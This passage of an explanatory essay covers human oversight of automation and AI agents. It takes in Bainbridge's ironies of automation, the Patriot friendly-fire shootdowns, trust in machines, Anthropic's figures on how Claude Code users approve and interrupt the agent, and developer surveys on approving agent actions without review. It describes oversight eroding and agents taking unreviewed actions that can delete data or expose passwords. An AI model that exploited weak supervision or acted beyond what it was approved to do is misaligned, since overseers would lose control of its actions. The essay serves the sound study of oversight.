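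Another House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would subject any intentionally lethal use of such weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a supervisor with a stop button might satisfy the requirement, even if the weapon acts too fast for the button to matter. The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This independent check could catch more errors than an extra signature would. But the outdated military record at Minab was also a source that didn't use AI, so the rule would work only if the second source were recent and separate from the first.

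## What delegation does to the operator

An organisation that delegates a task to a machine usually still needs the person who used to perform it. Pilots watch the autopilot fly, and programmers read code that an AI agent has written. "Operator" can mean either the organisation or this person. The organisation chooses the machine and keeps the savings, while the person has to watch the machine, take over when it fails, and often answer for what it did.

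### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this change. It deals with industrial plants, with some examples from aviation. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people might expect. A designer who considers people unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they can't automate a task they don't know how to specify, so they leave it to the person. Automation therefore takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves the person with the hard ones, often with little support.

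An operator who delegates control loses the practice that the hard parts of the job require. Someone who regularly runs a plant by hand can bring the process smoothly to a new level in a few actions. A beginner overcorrects, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. This person takes over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

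Operators' knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would never get to learn it that way. Even an expert needs time to find out what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

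Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year, five of them hard, and five crews who share them equally. Each crew deals with 20 a year. If automation takes over the 95 easy ones, each crew deals with one. Suppose also that practised crews mishandle 1 percent of easy disturbances and 10 percent of hard ones, which gives an average of 1.45 mistakes a year. If lack of practice raises the second figure to 30 percent, the crews make 1.5 mistakes a year on the hard cases alone. The plant is then no safer than before, even though the automation never makes a mistake. If simulator training keeps the figure at 10 percent, the number of mistakes falls to 0.5 a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

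In June 2009, an Air France airliner was flying overnight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings. One of them repeatedly pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had also had little chance to learn on the job, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that altitude.

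Attention lapses on a long watch, as Mackworth's observers showed, and Bainbridge describes another problem that would remain even if attention were perfect. The organisation installed the machine because it decides faster or better than the person, but then asks the person to check its decisions. Someone who can't work out the answer in time can't verify the machine's answer, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. If the person disagrees with the machine, it's unclear whose answer to follow.

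The remedies have their own ironies. Organisations train people to follow written procedures, but these can't cover every fault, so they also rely on people to improvise. Simulators can teach general problem-solving strategies but can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. Because a more reliable system gives people less practice, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to the whole field of human factors engineering, which tries to fit machines and work to people. They apply the idea that a solution can make its problem worse to the field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

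Some of Bainbridge's proposals are easy to carry out. Operators could run the process by hand for a short part of each shift. They may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where staff switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Designers could also make failures obvious. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, for example by opening a valve wider and wider to make up for a leak. The operator may see nothing unusual until the controller can no longer compensate, and then has to take over a plant that is far out of control.

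### What 18 experiments found

Bainbridge's argument rests mostly on reasoning and examples. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which people did a task with different degrees of automation, which they summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a function or also took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

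For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result, which is 1 if every increase in automation improved the result, −1 if every increase made it worse, and 0 if there was no consistent direction. The average correlation with performance was 0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. People also understood the current situation less well as automation increased (−0.29). Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

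The loss was most likely when automation selected an action as well as analysing information. A doctor who is shown a probable diagnosis must keep thinking about the patient to work out the treatment, but she can stop if the program recommends the treatment too. When there is time for a person to choose, an organisation that wants its staff to be able to take over should therefore be more cautious about automating the choice than the analysis.

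The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction, and found a 3.1 percent probability of getting such a loss by chance. A two-sided test would double this to about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent limit. Rank correlations also measure only the consistency of an effect and don't show its size. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of professionals in complex, realistic settings.

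Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings apply to complex systems. In a study they published in 2019, trained crews at a simulated nuclear plant worked manually or with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling faults, and on one measure it improved their awareness of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was in a plant valve and the procedure system kept working. The study therefore tested whether a working aid helps people handle a plant fault, not what they do when the aid fails. The awareness measure covered how important each reading was, not its value at the time. The crews' ratings of how out of touch they felt with the process did follow the predicted trend. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference in performance.

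In *The Harder They Fall?*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their sceptical conclusions. The point about the valve is a strong objection to their study, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence from experienced crews. Even Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces.

Better design may also reduce the loss. According to *What to Automate* (2013), the harms typically arise because designers fix the type and level of automation in advance. Adaptive automation changes the division of work with the situation or the person's workload, so people can do some of the task by hand and stay in practice. Another approach is to show people how the system reached its answer. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a 2021 talk at NASA, Wickens, who named the lumberjack effect, included an experiment on the benefits of such transparency in an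 imperfect air traffic control aid.

Checking a machine's reasoning takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks approaching objects by radar, classifies them by software and shoots them down with missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

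On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the crew. The crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

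The inquiry summary that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004 found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered such missiles from around the world rather than the known Iraqi threat. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats rather than spot false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew were working alone, without the wider picture of friendly aircraft. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

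The crew were in the loop because they gave the order to fire, and they followed the rules for self-defence. But little in their training or equipment gave them reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in response to the apparent missile, but did not intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The people in charge may have believed that the battery still needed their approval to fire.

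In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's record and credited the system with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, but noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust software designed for much heavier missile attacks. The Board recommended giving crews more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

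Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But there were so few enemy missiles that two of the 11 objects the Patriots hit in these engagements, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Trusting the system would have been much safer in the war its designers expected, with many missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that routine drills don't give crews the expertise to supervise such a system. A crew's veto loses much of its value if the army teaches them to trust the machine. But a crew that doubted every symbol might have let a real missile through, so the crew needed to know when to doubt the system.

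### How trust grows and breaks

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguish three ways people treat automation. Use is the decision to switch it on or off, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would help. They also describe abuse, in which designers or managers automate a job without considering the effects on the people who do it.

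In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts, 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the navigation system had been estimating the ship's position ever since. The officers misused the system by trusting its display despite other signs that should have made them suspicious. In 1987 a crew driving freight locomotives in Maryland passed a stop signal and moved into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. The crew had taped over a warning whistle. This was disuse, as was the Tupolev captain's decision at Überlingen to follow the controller instead of the collision-avoidance system.

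People learn to trust a machine largely by using it, but they learn little about rare failures that way. If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, someone who uses it 300 times has about a 74 percent chance of never seeing a failure. After 300 uses without one, that person can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 100 uses. Many people would feel much surer of the machine than this evidence justifies. An organisation that pooled the records of 20 such users would expect to find about six failures, so it could discover a risk that most of those users had never seen.

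When people do see a machine fail, they may trust it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do, and let them rely on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

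In a 2018 paper, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The limit on the size of each adjustment made little difference. This suggests that a little control can make people comfortable with a machine even if it does little to help them correct its mistakes, and an approval button could have the same effect.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because that aversion was strongest in people who had seen the algorithm err.

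### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people change the way they oversee Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

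Anthropic thinks that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. In the terms used for weapons, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the new form of oversight works as well. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). A user can be good at noticing these problems and still miss a dangerous command.

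The change may also partly reflect who the experienced users are. The data on approvals cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The trend towards less approval is probably still real. In later figures from Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands.

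The agent's longest turns are getting longer, which gives users more to watch. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

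### Approving what one does not understand

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used AI coding agents in August and September 2026. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 percent worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

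Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action by the agent without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. An agent can delete data or expose a password while writing a program without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code can miss these actions.

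Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such awareness. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also skipped close review more often than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey doesn't show why, but some of these developers may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as Claude Code's experienced users appear to do.

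In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar habits. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21 percent approved by default. One of 18 interviewees said that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster. In the wider survey of 115 people, 73 percent believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 63 percent had doubts about whether it was doing what it claimed.

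Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to present themselves as more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 responses, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, but both surveys found that people often approve actions without checking them closely.

The work that remains is much as Bainbridge described. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The demanding activities they named most often were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

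Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66 percent mentioned reliability, and 59 percent asked for an agent that works within limits, shows what it is doing, or can undo its mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that visibility and reversibility may matter more as agents improve, because people get less practice at catching the failures that remain.

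People may object to an action even when the agent does it well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an AI agent for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least when it sent an email to a professor, with trust averaging 3.1 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65. Checking which assignment to submit had higher stakes, but the students could verify the answer and their trust didn't fall in the same way. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an action that the person wouldn't have authorised, even if the result is good. The study had too few students and tasks to fully separate the effects of stakes and reversibility, but the result fits what the developers asked for.

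Setting limits in advance would avoid many of these interruptions, but people may lack the skill to do it. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Most rules just required the agent to ask, so participants still had to make the decisions while they were busy, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

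The limits that developers set also depend heavily on the individual. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in how much autonomy agents received, and differences between activities for only 2 percent. If an employer lets each developer set the limits, one may therefore give an agent more freedom in security work than another gives it in writing documentation.

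### The moral crumple zone

Some people delegate hoping to avoid blame, but it often falls on the employee nearest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

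One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the staff took this to mean the valve had closed. Many accounts blamed the accident on their mistakes, although the panel did not directly show the valve's position.

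The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting, to prevent needless braking. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system to stop it from interfering with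 Uber's own software.

Nobody could have responded to that alarm in time, but an attentive driver wouldn't have needed it. At about 70 km/h, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 56 metres to stop. A car that stays at that speed covers the same distance in just under three seconds. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. She had spent much of the journey looking down, and records showed her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at a work device.

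The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seems to work. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras in its cars. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

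The legal outcome fits Elish's description, since only the person in the seat was convicted. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests, because she could have braked at any time. Many people would say that she accepted a duty to watch when she took the job. Uber put someone in the car because the software was experimental, and Herzberg's safety depended on that person, so long uneventful stretches didn't excuse a failure to watch.

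This reply is convincing about things that a person can choose, and Vasquez could have put the phone away. It's less convincing about lapses of attention, which nobody can avoid while watching an uneventful road for hours, even if they accepted the job of doing so. Uber was also in a much better position than Vasquez to know how attention declines and to do something about it.

One test of how much to blame an individual is whether another competent and careful person would probably have acted differently. Most Patriot crews with the same training, the same display and the same minute to decide would probably have fired at the Tornado, so the crew that did deserves little blame. A careful test driver would have kept the phone out of sight, so Vasquez deserves some blame. Uber is also to blame, because it gave one person a job that needs two.

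With AI agents, the distance between the person and the action may be greater still. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the consequences of an agent's actions fall on the people and institutions around it, because the model has no career or reputation to lose. Engineers can repair the problem by retraining the model or switching it off, but that prospect doesn't deter the model as the prospect of dismissal deters an employee. DeBardeleben largely agrees with holding the organisation liable, as people already do with autopilots and medical devices, but warns that liability mostly matters after the harm unless the organisation turns it into limits, checks and records beforehand. He also argues that the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to approve and audit it.

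An employer can easily turn a developer into a moral crumple zone by requiring them to sign off on more code than anyone can read. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that developers were "very pressured" to use an AI tool that added more work than it saved. Anyone who accepts responsibility for an agent can reasonably ask for enough time to check its work and the authority to stop it. An employer that refuses either has little right to blame the developer for missing a mistake.
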